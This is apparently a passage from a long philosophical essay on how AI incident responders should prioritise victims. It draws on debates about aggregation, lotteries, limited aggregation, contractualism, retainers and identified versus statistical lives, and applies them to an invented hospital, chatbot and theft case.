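Otsuka's objection to tie-breaking is probably sound, but it should trouble only those who reject aggregation altogether. Responders can accept that equal claims add up and save the five for that reason. Even those who side with Taurek can agree that a provider able to withdraw a faulty update everywhere should do so, rather than withdraw it from only one hospital, because the wider fix is better for some people and worse for nobody.

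### Coins and weighted lotteries

Saving the five outright gives the chatbot's user no chance. In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome explains why this might be unfair even if it is right. He separates claims from other reasons for giving somebody a good, and holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided, a lottery gives each an equal chance of it, which is a partial substitute for the good. Broome treats fairness as only one consideration, which a large enough gain in overall good can outweigh.

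*The Individualist Lottery* (Jens Timmermann, 2004) proposes a draw that takes account of every person without comparing the sizes of groups. In the running example, each of the six people in danger would hold one ticket. The team draws a ticket, goes to the person who holds it, and then helps everyone else it can in the same place. If the ticket belongs to any of the five patients, the team saves all five, so the hospital has a five-in-six chance of being chosen.

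| Rule | Chatbot user's chance | Each patient's chance | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | About 4.33 |
| Always save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Compared with always saving the five, the weighted lottery loses two-thirds of a life on average, and the coin loses two lives. The gap widens quickly in larger cases. If the larger group has n people and the smaller has m, the coin loses (n − m)/2 lives on average and the weighted lottery loses m(n − m)/(n + m). With fifty people against one, these are 24.5 lives and about 0.96. The weighted lottery always loses fewer than m lives on average, however large n becomes, because its chance of picking the smaller group shrinks as n grows.

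Even so, one time in six the team would leave five patients to die to save one user. Parfit concedes that the case for equal chances has some merit but thinks the loss of life outweighs it. He adds that having one's claim outweighed is bad luck, and that a coin toss only moves the bad luck to somebody else. Someone who cares about fairness could still reply that it is better for luck to fall on people through a procedure that gave everyone a chance. With five lives at stake against one, it is hard to see how giving the user that chance justifies the risk to the five patients.

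A lottery sacrifices far fewer lives on average when the groups are nearly equal. With five people against four, tossing a coin saves half a life fewer on average than helping the five, and a lottery weighted by group size saves 4/9 of a life fewer. When the groups are equal, a lottery saves as many lives as any other choice and also stops the team from favouring a victim it happens to like. Responders to AI incidents will often be unable to tell in the first hour whether four people are in danger or five. A lottery is a reasonable way to settle such cases, and some hospitals have used one when drugs were short.

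### Half a million small thefts

If responders may add up claims, they have to decide how to weigh the payment agent's $20 million in small thefts. US agencies compare money with deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024.

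At that value, the five deaths at the hospital would cost $68.5 million and the chatbot user's death $13.7 million. A cost-benefit ranking therefore puts the hospital first, the thefts second and the chatbot's user last. Any value between $4 million and $20 million gives the same order. An analyst might count the thefts at less than $20 million, since theft moves money to somebody else and a bank may return it. That could put the user ahead of the thefts, but with enough additional victims the thefts would rank higher again.

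Giving extra weight to people who are worse off would also raise the number of theft victims needed to outweigh the user's death. If the team valued that death at ten times the agency's figure, it would still have to stop the thefts first once they had more than about 3.4 million victims.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a form of limited aggregation, the view that claims may be added up only when each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Kamm and Scanlon hold similar views. In Voorhoeve's version, a person's claim is stronger the more that help would improve their well-being and the worse off they would be without it. On his view, responders should add up the claims that are strong enough to count, weighting each by its strength, and choose the option that satisfies the largest total.

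Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, argues that a weaker claim is relevant to a stranger's stronger one only if the person with the weaker claim, caring about themselves as much as morality allows, could put their own claim first. A person may save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so claims against paraplegia are relevant to a death, and enough of them can outweigh it. Claims against a headache are irrelevant, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one. Nor may anyone keep $40 when giving it up would certainly save a stranger's life, so the thefts are irrelevant to the user's claim, however many there are, and the user moves ahead of them. The hospital stays first because its five patients each have a claim as strong as the user's.

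Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mainly students and readers of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 percent thought enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but no number of headaches could, a view called limited aggregation. 31 percent thought neither could, and 4 percent thought both could. The respondents were not representative even of philosophers, so the result mainly shows that limited aggregation appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

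The test depends on comparing one person with one other. Parfit had already pointed out that a thousand lesser pains within a single life could be worse than one day of agony. He thought that someone who would still prevent one person's agony, however many others would suffer lesser pains, might have to either accept Taurek's view or stop assuming that the most urgent claim is always the one that prevents the worst outcome. Limited aggregationists who focus on whom to save can drop that assumption. They can say that $20 million in thefts may be a worse outcome than one death, but that the user still has the stronger claim to help.

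Taurek's hypothetical agreement is a harder problem for defenders of limited aggregation. Suppose that the same 500,000 people use both the payment service and the chatbot, and that none of them knows who the endangered user will be. At $13.7 million for a statistical life, avoiding a one-in-500,000 risk of death is worth about $27 to each of them, while the theft costs each of them $40. They could all agree in advance that responders should stop the thefts first. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that nobody made this agreement, and that by the time the team has to choose, the risk has already fallen on one particular person. But Taurek's case for the coast guard captain also relied on an agreement that may have been only hypothetical. Anyone who uses such an agreement to justify saving the five needs a further reason not to use one to justify stopping the thefts first.

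### Incidents that harm people unequally

In the invented case, everyone in each incident faces the same harm, but real incidents would be more mixed. Of 500,000 people who lose $40, a few may miss a rent payment or go without medicine. If the theft gave each victim a one-in-500,000 chance of dying, it would cause one death on average, as many as the chatbot. Tomlin (2017) writes in *On Limited Aggregation* that Otsuka rejects adding up many people's low risks of death to weigh them against one person's certainty of serious harm. But if responders learned which victim would go without medicine, they would have to consider a second person's claim to be saved from death.

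Tomlin shows that limited aggregation faces serious difficulties when people in the same group face harms of different severity. In his examples, ten people facing mild impairment outweigh one facing severe impairment, and ten facing severe impairment outweigh one facing death. Mild impairment can count against severe impairment but not against death.

Suppose that AI agents at two clinics are giving patients the wrong treatment. At clinic A, 100 people face mild impairment, and at clinic B, ten people face severe impairment. The responders set off for clinic A because the claims there are relevant and larger in total. On the way, they learn that another patient at clinic A is dying. If they judge relevance by comparing every claim with the strongest one anywhere, which is now the dying patient's, the 100 milder claims no longer count. The ten severe claims at clinic B outweigh the one death,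 so the responders must abandon clinic A because someone there is in greater danger than they thought.

They can avoid this by comparing each claim only with those at the other clinic, but that gives the wrong result in a different case. Clinic A has one dying patient, and clinic B has ten people facing severe impairment, who narrowly outweigh the death. Then one mild case arrives at clinic A and a billion arrive at clinic B. The mild case at A counts because it competes only with impairments, while the billion at B do not count because they compete with a death. People with identical claims would be treated differently, and the single mild case could send the responders to clinic A even though clinic B has far more new cases.

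Tomlin tries two further ways of deciding which claim to compare with which, and both fail in similar cases. He suspects that no rule can treat equal claims alike and also ensure that an extra victim never makes an incident less worth attending. He had been ready to accept limited aggregation of this kind until he worked out these cases. *The Relevance View* (Mann 2021) defends and extends limited aggregation in reply. But the case of the dying patient is especially damaging to its use by responders, because reports of extra victims keep arriving during an emergency, and operators would have a reason to hide them.

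### Horton's dilemma

Tomlin suggested that matching claims step by step might help, and *Relevance rides again?* (van Gils and Tomlin, 2020) explores views of this kind. Responders would first ask whether enough relevant claims on the other side outweighed the strongest claim. If so, they would set those claims aside and go on to the next strongest. A small claim could then count against a moderate one even though a death was also at stake.

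Horton (2018) argues in *Always Aggregate* that limited aggregation faces a fatal dilemma however its defenders match the claims. Hart (2025) restates the dilemma in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* with four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Each is twice as serious as the next, so four lost limbs balance a death and four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, but lost fingers are irrelevant to a death.

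In a hypothetical case, responders can repair only one of two AI models that control machinery in factories and hospitals. Repairing the first would save one person from death, and repairing the second would save 1,000 people from losing a finger. They should repair the first. They then learn that the first repair would also prevent 100 cases of paraplegia, while the second would also prevent five lost limbs. If they weigh the competing claims starting with the strongest, the five lost limbs outweigh the death, and the 1,000 lost fingers outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia. They would then have to repair the second model, even though the first repair would prevent more of the newly discovered injuries, and worse ones. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can have this result.

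A defender of limited aggregation can insist on repairing the first model. But taken separately, the five lost limbs still outweigh the death, and the 1,000 lost fingers still outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia, so two groups that each win on their own would lose together. This is the other horn of Horton's dilemma, and Hart shows that limited aggregation cannot escape it. Pairing the same four groups differently also reverses the result. If the death competes with the lost fingers and the paraplegia with the lost limbs, the death and the paraplegia win.

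Hart thinks that limited aggregationists can accept this. A football team whose players are each better than their opponents can lose to a side that plays better together, because a player's value depends on the others. Similarly, whether a lost finger counts depends on whether someone else faces death. This explains why the reversal can happen and answers the charge of plain inconsistency. The practical difficulty remains, because two response teams, each choosing within one pair, could both follow the rule and together save the limbs and fingers, while a coordinator choosing for both would have saved the dying person and those facing paraplegia. An agency that adopted the rule would first have to decide who makes which choice.

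Horton's second argument concerns risk and repeated decisions. In an invented example, a team makes 500,000 separate choices between preventing a $40 theft and removing a one-in-500,000 risk of death from somebody. Each time it may reasonably prevent the theft, because people run risks that small to save less money. Over the whole series, it prevents $20 million in thefts and allows one death on average. Limited aggregation forbids that result when the team faces both harms in a single choice. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk is not essential to the puzzle. Wu argues that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that those principles fail on other grounds. Responders who decide case by case might still want to check the combined effect of their decisions periodically.

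### Dividing the responders' time

Most of these examples, like the invented case, force a choice between whole groups, but the firms in October 2026 had many responders and could divide them among clients. Tomlin points out that healthcare budgets are similar, because any two patients could usually both get treatment, although not everyone can. Voorhoeve's rule applies to claims that cannot both be satisfied, so a manager with a shared budget cannot use it to decide what to do.

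In a case adapted from one of Tomlin's examples, a firm has 100 hours of responders' time. One hour is enough to disconnect an agent that is about to kill a patient. The other 99 hours could protect either nine people from severe impairment or 9,900 from mild impairment. If the firm compares every claim with the patient's, it must ignore the mild impairments and protect the nine, even though the patient is already safe. It makes more sense to rank the remaining claims again once the patient is safe, as a sensible response team would probably do.

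Starting afresh works less well when the patient does not get help. If saving the patient would take 50 hours, the firm might instead spend 25 hours protecting ten people from severe impairment, which is enough to outweigh the death. It is then unclear whether the firm may spend the other 25 hours on mild impairments. These are irrelevant to a death, and the hours could have gone towards saving the patient. But the patient's claim has already been outweighed by claims that were serious enough. Tomlin put questions like this to other people, who disagreed, and did not settle them.

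### A fixed line instead of a comparison

The difficulties with mixed groups arise because one person's claim can change whether another person's claim counts. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a threshold approach in place of such comparisons. In a simple version, responders would draw a fixed line, say at death and permanent severe injury. They would add up all the claims above the line first and consider the rest only to break a tie.

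With such a line, learning that a patient at clinic A was dying could never count against going there. The responders would have chosen clinic B from the start, because only its patients faced severe impairment, and the extra death would have strengthened the case for clinic A. Horton's reversals disappear too, since each claim has the same status in every grouping. The rule also puts the chatbot's user ahead of the thefts. But it means that no number of harms just below the line can outweigh a single harm just above it, which is the result that comparing claims with each other was meant to avoid. If a lost finger falls below the line and a lost limb above it, the team would have to save one limb and let a million people lose a finger.

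Every version of limited aggregation therefore has an unwelcome result, and critics continue to find more. *A New Puzzle for Limited Aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) presents one that does not depend on how people ought to treat risk. Full aggregation is simpler and more consistent, but it requires responders to let the chatbot's user die if they could instead prevent enough $40 thefts. Tomlin finds that hard to accept but still considers full aggregation an open option.

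When incidents threaten equally serious harm, the case for helping the larger number is strong, and most of the remaining dispute is about how to explain it. Responders should count the people in danger rather than the incidents or the clients who call. The case for putting the chatbot's user before the thefts is weaker, because it depends on an intuition that nobody has yet turned into a rule without strange results in other cases. Those results arise mainly when harms within an incident differ or when responders make many decisions in a row. They do not arise in the invented case, where a fixed line and Voorhoeve's comparison both put the hospital first, the user second and the thefts last.

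## Other reasons for helping one party before another

Responders often have to choose between incidents that threaten similar numbers of people with similar harm, and may then consider who called first, who has paid, or who could have prevented the problem. Medical ethicists have studied such grounds the longest. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight principles for distributing resources such as organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters morally, and flawed if it lets something irrelevant affect who gets help. An insufficient principle can be useful when combined with others, but combining a flawed principle with others does not fix it. They conclude that no single principle is enough. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes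 that other scholars dispute their positions in many ways.

An organ helps one patient, but an afternoon of a response team's work may help one office or a whole city. Some of the principles therefore matter more for AI incidents than in medicine, and others hardly apply.

### Lotteries and queues

Persad and colleagues would keep lotteries as one part of a larger system. A lottery is quick, requires little knowledge of the people involved and is hard to corrupt. But it gives someone who would gain four months of life the same chance as someone who would gain forty years. *Lottery or Triage?* describes recommendations from the COVID-19 pandemic that addressed this problem by selecting randomly only between patients with similar prognoses.

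When AI incidents are nearly tied for priority, a lottery might be especially useful if the responders are private firms, because it resists corruption and these firms can profit from choosing the victim who will bring them the most business later. But if responders drew among reports instead of people, an operator whose software filed fifty automatic alerts about one fault would have fifty chances of getting help.

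Some people object to any lottery when lives are at stake. Participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* rejected a lottery and preferred to treat patients in order of arrival, but then worried that people with better access to a hospital would get there sooner. Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served because well-off people hear about a treatment earlier, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare.

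An operator's place in the queue for help with an AI incident depends on when it notices that something is wrong. Suppose dosing agents at two hospitals begin to fail at midnight. One hospital has software that checks each dose against the patient's record, and it calls for help at 12:10 a.m. At the other, a nurse spots a wrong dose at 5 a.m., and the hospital calls then. The only response team is busy until 6 a.m. If it takes the calls in order, it goes first to the hospital that has had nearly six hours to switch to paper charts, while the one that found out an hour ago waits. Good monitoring costs money, so the queue favours rich operators, much as a hospital queue favours rich patients. If AI agents start placing the calls, the order could depend on whose software is a few seconds faster.

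This could encourage operators to monitor their systems, but those that detect faults early already benefit by losing less, and patients do not choose how well their hospital monitors its software.

A better argument for respecting the order of arrival is that it lets doctors avoid taking a ventilator from one patient when another arrives. Responders likewise have reason not to abandon a half-contained intrusion, but that reason applies only to work already under way, so it doesn't justify giving priority to whoever has been waiting longest.

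### The worst off, the youngest and the best prospects

Emergency rooms treat the sickest patients first, but Persad and colleagues reject this rule when resources are truly scarce. It ignores how much a patient will gain from treatment. It also passes over someone with a progressive disease who will be worse off later, which makes sense only if there will be enough help by then. Sending responders wherever the damage is greatest raises the same problem, because some AI incidents are progressive too. An agent that has reached one minor server may do no harm today but control a water plant's pumps by the weekend. Responders can still put the worst incidents first if they count harm still to come as part of severity, rather than ranking incidents by the damage done when the call comes.

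Priority for the young has little use in AI incident triage. The case for it is that people who die at 20 have had less life than people who die at 70, and since everyone ages, a rule that favours the young need not treat anyone unequally over a lifetime. Persad and colleagues would still not put infants ahead of young adults, who have begun projects and not yet completed them. But a company has no lifespan comparable to a person's, and responders seldom know the ages of the people whom an AI system endangers. They might use age to choose between a children's ward and a ward for the very old, but finding out the ages of a chatbot's users would waste time.

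The principle of saving the most lives can be applied to AI incidents with little adaptation. Persad and colleagues think it needs no special justification when other things are equal, but they leave open whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten.

In medicine, ranking by prognosis gives priority to the patients who would gain the most years of life from treatment. The counterpart for AI incidents is ranking by how much harm a team could prevent by responding. If a team has a one-in-five chance of stopping an agent that threatens five patients, it would save one life on average by responding to that incident. It would save 1.8 on average by responding to another incident where it has a nine-in-ten chance of saving two patients. Prognosis makes no difference in the invented case of the hospital, the chatbot and the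 payment agent only because the team in that case succeeds wherever it goes.

Ranking by prognosis also favours operators with good monitoring, because a team works faster when it has complete logs, recent backups and a working off switch. This advantage would be unfair in a queue, but it is relevant here because better logs let the team save more people. The drawback is that the same small hospitals and utilities may come last in every emergency. Persad and colleagues consider prognosis insufficient on its own for a similar reason, since it measures the total benefit but not how that benefit is distributed.

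### Usefulness and past service

Persad and colleagues allow priority for people others depend on, such as workers who make influenza vaccine in a pandemic. These workers get the vaccine first because more people will then live, not because their own lives count for more. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, this kind of priority can be useful for front-line health workers in a pandemic but is problematic for transplants, because all patients have equal moral worth.

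AI incidents are usually closer to the pandemic, because the parties asking for help are often organisations that keep other people safe. If an agent shuts down a power utility, the hospitals, pumping stations and telephone networks it supplies will soon need help too. Responders can prevent those later emergencies by restoring the utility first.

Responders may have even better reason to repair their own systems. Suppose ten teams each contain one incident a day until an attack on their shared software halves their speed, leaving them able to contain only five a day in total. If two teams spend a day repairing the software, the other eight contain four incidents that day, and all ten teams can contain ten a day from then on. After two days they have contained 14 incidents, instead of ten without the repair. However, the repair leaves one more incident uncontained on the first day, and its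 victims could reasonably ask for proof that the repair was necessary.

Everyone has an incentive to claim to be essential, and responders who put themselves first are judging their own claim. Committees that rationed dialysis machines in Seattle in the 1960s considered social worth, and critics attacked them for favouring parents and churchgoers. Responders can reduce this danger by ranking functions rather than organisations, so that a hospital's dosing system gets priority but its billing system does not. Persad and colleagues make a similar point about funeral directors, who may be essential in an influenza pandemic but not in a shortage of intensive-care beds.

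Reciprocity gives people priority for what they have already done for others. Persad and colleagues would limit it to irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices, such as past organ donors. A town might qualify if its residents had gone without water because their utility disconnected itself to stop an agent from spreading to neighbouring towns. Few operators will have made a comparable sacrifice. Operators that report an incident early, at some risk of embarrassment or a lawsuit, also help others, but money or legal protection would be a better reward because it doesn't take responders away from anyone else.

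### Paying in advance

Persad and colleagues dismiss ability to pay in one sentence as an implausible way to distribute scarce life-saving treatment. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey of about 750 people in Jordan, only 0.1 percent chose payment as the most important principle for allocating a donor organ. Yet retainers were the clearest basis on which response firms ranked callers in October 2026.

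A defender of retainers can argue that they increase the number of responders as well as reserving some for clients. A firm has to train responders and pay them through quiet months, and retainer fees let it employ more of them. For example, a firm might be able to support 60 responders on emergency fees alone and 100 with retainers. If retainer clients needed 30 responders and other callers needed 50, the firm could help everyone, but without retainers it could cover only three-quarters of the work. The firm has also promised to help its retainer clients, and some may have kept no team of their own because they relied on that promise.

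In a surge, however, retainers can make other callers worse off. If the clients and the other callers each need 80 responders, the clients take 80 and the others get 20, a quarter of what they need. If nobody had held a retainer and everyone had competed equally for the 60 responders, the other callers would have got three-eighths of what they need. The case for retainers is therefore strongest when few clients call at once and weaker when incidents cluster, which is when triage is necessary.

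A firm's promise to its retainer clients still matters in a surge, but it has limits. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should miss the meeting to pull a child out of a pond. Similarly, a firm should leave a client that is only losing money if another caller's patients will die without help. The firm can compensate the client later, which it could not do for patients who died. When incidents are comparable, the firm can fairly help the retainer client first, because it must disappoint somebody and has made a promise to one of them. Firms could write an exception for threats to life into their contracts, so that clients know what they are buying. Public agencies that charge no fees have made no such promise, so they have no reason to rank victims by payment.

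### Victims of a developer's own system

Suppose the developer of the payment agent can either stop the thefts or lend its engineers to the hospital, whose dosing agent another company built. Does the developer owe more to the people its own product is stealing from?

The developer put the system on the market and made money from it. Most people think that a duty not to harm others is stricter than a duty to help them, and a developer that lets its own agent go on stealing is more than a bystander. Similarly, a driver who has run someone over may not leave the scene to volunteer at a hospital. But the five patients stand to lose far more, and it makes no difference to them whose software is killing them. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that contractualism does not require donors to put people with whom they have a special relationship,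 or victims of injustice, ahead of worse-off strangers. That conclusion applies imperfectly here, because most donors did not cause the harm they are paying to relieve.

Whom the developer should help first depends largely on whether it can make up for the harm afterwards. It can repay the 500,000 theft victims with interest, so it can send its engineers to the hospital first and still do its duty to both groups. But if releasing the agent was permissible because everyone could expect to benefit, the people it harmed may seem to have no complaint, and so no claim to repayment. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that theories which judge risks only by what people could expect beforehand often cannot explain why victims should get compensation. This seems a good reason to doubt those theories rather than the duty to repay.

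When a developer's own system threatens someone's life, the developer cannot rely on compensating the victim later. If another company's system poses an equal threat to one stranger, the developer should help its own victim first. Its duty is much less clear if the other system threatens five people. Its own victim could argue that the developer created the danger, but the five could reply that they should not die to spare the developer responsibility for a death. The developer's special duty to its own victim is also weaker when criminals have misused a sound product. In practice, a developer will face this choice less often than these examples suggest, because its engineers know their own model best and may have no access to anyone else's.

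### Victims who ignored warnings

Imagine two water utilities in equal danger from hackers. One installed every urgent security update on the day it came out, and the hackers got in through a previously unknown flaw. The other ignored a public warning for a month. It seems unfair for the careful utility to go without help because the other was careless, and a rule that favoured careful operators might persuade more utilities to install updates.

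But the people who ignored the warning are usually not the ones who will suffer. For example, a water utility's technician or budget committee may make the mistake, but the town's residents lose their water. Responders would also have to investigate fault in the middle of an emergency. Persad and colleagues object to similar inquiries into patients' lifestyles because they can be slow, intrusive and demeaning. A small utility may have had only one person to read hundreds of warnings, many of them false alarms. The threat of lower priority is also a weak incentive, since an operator that did not install an update to prevent a serious attack is unlikely to install it to keep its place in a queue.

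Responders can consider a party's future conduct instead of its past carelessness. Persad and colleagues mention giving priority to people who agree to improve their health and so use fewer resources. A response team could require an operator to disconnect compromised systems and install missing updates, because an operator that refuses will soon need help again. Insurers, courts and regulators can deal with past carelessness later, when there is time to establish who was at fault. The exception is someone who knowingly took a risk that endangered nobody else, such as an investor who switched off the loss limits on a personal trading agent. If that investor and one who left the limits on faced equal losses, responders could fairly help the careful one first.

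### A state's own residents

A country's response agency has a reason to help residents before foreigners. Residents pay for the agency and have to obey its orders, so they can reasonably expect its help when they need it. In Taurek's example, the islanders had an equal claim to the coast guard's ship, though a foreigner would have had no claim to it. If every state looked after its own residents, everyone would have somebody responsible for them.

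Death is as great a loss to someone abroad as to someone at home, and many states have no agency capable of containing a serious AI incident. Their residents would have nobody to help them if other governments helped only their own. This is a bigger problem for AI than for floods or fires, because a few companies supply most of the widely used models. The government of the country where a company is based may be the only one with the power to make it withdraw a faulty update. If it does not help foreign victims, they cannot simply turn to their own governments.

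A state may therefore favour its residents when the harms are similar, but it should not do so when foreigners face much greater harm or when no other state can act. It would be hard to justify leaving five foreign patients to die in order to stop thefts of $40 at home. States can settle some of these choices in advance through mutual-aid agreements, which give foreigners their own claim to some of the responders' time. Sometimes helping abroad is also the best way to protect residents, since an agent spreading through foreign networks may reach domestic ones next.

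### Certain harm now or a small chance of catastrophe

So far every victim has been in certain danger. Suppose instead that the team can either save the five patients or disconnect another agent, which will probably do nothing but has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Disconnecting the agent would save a hundred lives on average, but would most likely save nobody.

Philosophers call people like the five patients identified lives. Statistical lives are those a precaution can be expected to save without anyone knowing whose they are. In a debate about HIV, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that all lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral basis for favouring identified people. On their view, health services should prefer prevention if it would save more lives than treating patients who are already ill. The philosopher Johann Frick examined their view critically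 in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* and developed an alternative in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015).

Frick's theory, ex ante contractualism, judges a choice by what each person could expect from it before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another has a 0.1 percent chance of failing for each child, so about 1,000 will die, but it protects the others completely. Frick would choose the risky vaccine, since it is the better bet for every child. But he would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names were known, because those children would have no chance of benefiting from it.

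This reasoning favours identified people over others who are only at risk. Frick describes a trapped miner, Jones, who will certainly die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead make the mine safer for 100 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but no other miner's claim to a two-point reduction in risk is as strong as Jones's claim to be rescued, so Frick would rescue Jones. The theory still favours the rescue if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick admits that here it "goes too far" and would let other moral considerations override it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise finds that the theory captures many intuitions about prevention but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

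Rüger's main objection to Frick's theory is that it makes too much depend on what the chooser knows. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving the hostages in them slightly but permanently disfigured. If the chooser can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save Zeta, because death is so much worse than disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being the one who would die. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, each can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. A chooser following Frick's theory would then let the person in the ordinary box die. A response team that followed it might have to reverse a decision after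 finding a user's name in a log.

Fried (2015) argues more broadly, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, that many principles contractualists offer for such cases are aggregation under another name. Fried argues that the rest, if applied generally, would forbid almost everything people do, because ordinary activities carry some risk of harming others.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a different reason for favouring identified people. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The risk of a death is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and the action must be justifiable to them, while there may be nobody in the box. On this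 view, a name matters only as evidence that there is somebody to consider. That could lower the priority of future generations, but it gives the team little reason to favour five patients over a million people who are already alive.

*Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a choice closer to the team's. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would raise each inhabitant's chance of survival by only one in two million. Curran argues that people who are sceptical of aggregation should treat each inhabitant's claim to help as extremely weak. The chance that anyone will die is also tiny, because everyone would die in the same unlikely event, so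 considering that chance instead of each person's own does not strengthen the case for the research. Rethink Priorities similarly prefers near-certain help for very poor people, such as bed nets against malaria, to tiny reductions in the risk of human extinction.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, defends the opposite answer without accepting that headaches can outweigh a death. He imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. If responders discount each New Yorker's claim to match their one in 10,000 risk of death, they must save a single identified Californian instead of all 800. Francis finds this impossible to believe. He also doubts that Frick can fix the theory by adding other moral considerations, because if those considerations gave the right answers about both lotteries and headaches, the original theory would be unnecessary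 in such cases.

Francis thinks even a small risk of death is relevant to a certain death, because in both cases the person stands to die. He would therefore eliminate a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. By the same reasoning, the team should disconnect the dangerous agent and leave the five patients. Francis credits Otsuka with suggesting that a government could justify saving the greater expected number by the kind of advance agreement that Taurek's islanders might have made. This justification might persuade even people who reject aggregation.

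Francis is right that people matter just as much even if nobody can name them yet, and Frick's concession about the 1,000 miners makes it hard to hold the contrary view consistently. But the example assumes that the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. During a real emergency, responders could easily overestimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened by a factor of a hundred. If the true chance were one in a million, disconnecting the agent would save one life on average, and the team should go to the hospital.

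## Philosophical arguments about whether those left without help are wronged

If the team in the invented case goes to the hospital, the chatbot's user may die. The team has good reasons to go there, but the user might still have a complaint against it. The five patients might also have a complaint if the team went to the user instead.

### Anscombe's question

Taurek took the example of the scarce drug from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In Foot's version, doctors are about to give one patient the whole dose when the five others arrive. Foot mainly wanted to know why the doctors may not kill somebody to save five, and took it for granted that they should give the drug to the five. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe questioned that assumption the same year in a short reply, *Who is Wronged?*

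Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, quotes Anscombe's central passage and defends much of it. Anscombe imagines a doctor who gives the drug to nobody. Every patient can complain, because the drug was there to meet a human need and the doctor wasted it. But if the doctor gives all of it to one patient and none to the other five, Anscombe denies that any of the five can say, "You owed it to me." If one patient could say so, all of them could, yet the doctor has to let somebody go without, and that person cannot say it. Anscombe concludes that each patient can claim only that the drug should go to them rather than to waste, so the doctor, who did not waste it, wronged nobody.

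By this reasoning, the response team wrongs nobody by going to the hospital, and would wrong nobody by going to the chatbot's user. It would wrong all six if it stayed in its office or knowingly spent the night on a system that needed no help.

Pummer (2022), in *Saving the Many or the Few*, states the argument that it is not wrong to save one person instead of several. Its premises are that saving the one wrongs nobody and that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. If the first premise is false, the people left behind have a complaint. If only the second is false, the rescuer may have acted wrongly even though none of them has a complaint.

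Anscombe had no objection to a doctor who saves five people instead of one because there are more of them. Munoz-Dardé explains that the number can be an intelligible reason for a choice without being a conclusive reason, one that would make any other choice wrong. Someone else may save the one person for another good reason, and neither has to follow Taurek's proposal and toss a coin first.

### Whether each of the five had a claim

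Anscombe's argument seems to assume that nobody can owe help to more people than they can save. But a person can owe more money than they have. A trader who owes ten suppliers $1,000 each and has only $3,000 left still owes each of them the full amount. Kiesewetter (2023), in *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number*, similarly points out that people can owe money even when they have a stronger reason to spend it on food for a hungry child. Anscombe could reply that the trader made ten agreements, while the doctor made none with the patients. But that reply needs a separate argument that strangers have no claim to be rescued, which the passage does not give.

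Pummer suggests that each of the five could complain that the doctor let five people die to save another patient but would not let one person die to save them. The chatbot's user has no matching complaint if the team goes to the hospital, because saving the user would have meant letting five people die.

Each of the five speaks only for themselves, but the complaint still depends on five deaths being a greater loss than one. Munoz-Dardé makes a similar objection to Scanlon's tie-breaking argument. Anscombe could agree that rescuers should decide differently when people on both sides need help instead of just one side, but deny that more people needing help on the same side changes anything. Rescuers already ignore some differences, such as whether the larger group is on their left or their right. Scanlon would have to show that group size is not another such difference.

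Munoz-Dardé admits that letting a billion people die to save one looks fanatical. Munoz-Dardé explains this by arguing that nobody may claim more than a reasonable share of a society's scarce resources, even to stay alive. This limit is sensible for a publicly funded response team, but it is hard to apply without counting people. One person's share is too large only because other people need the rest, and how much they need depends partly on how many there are.

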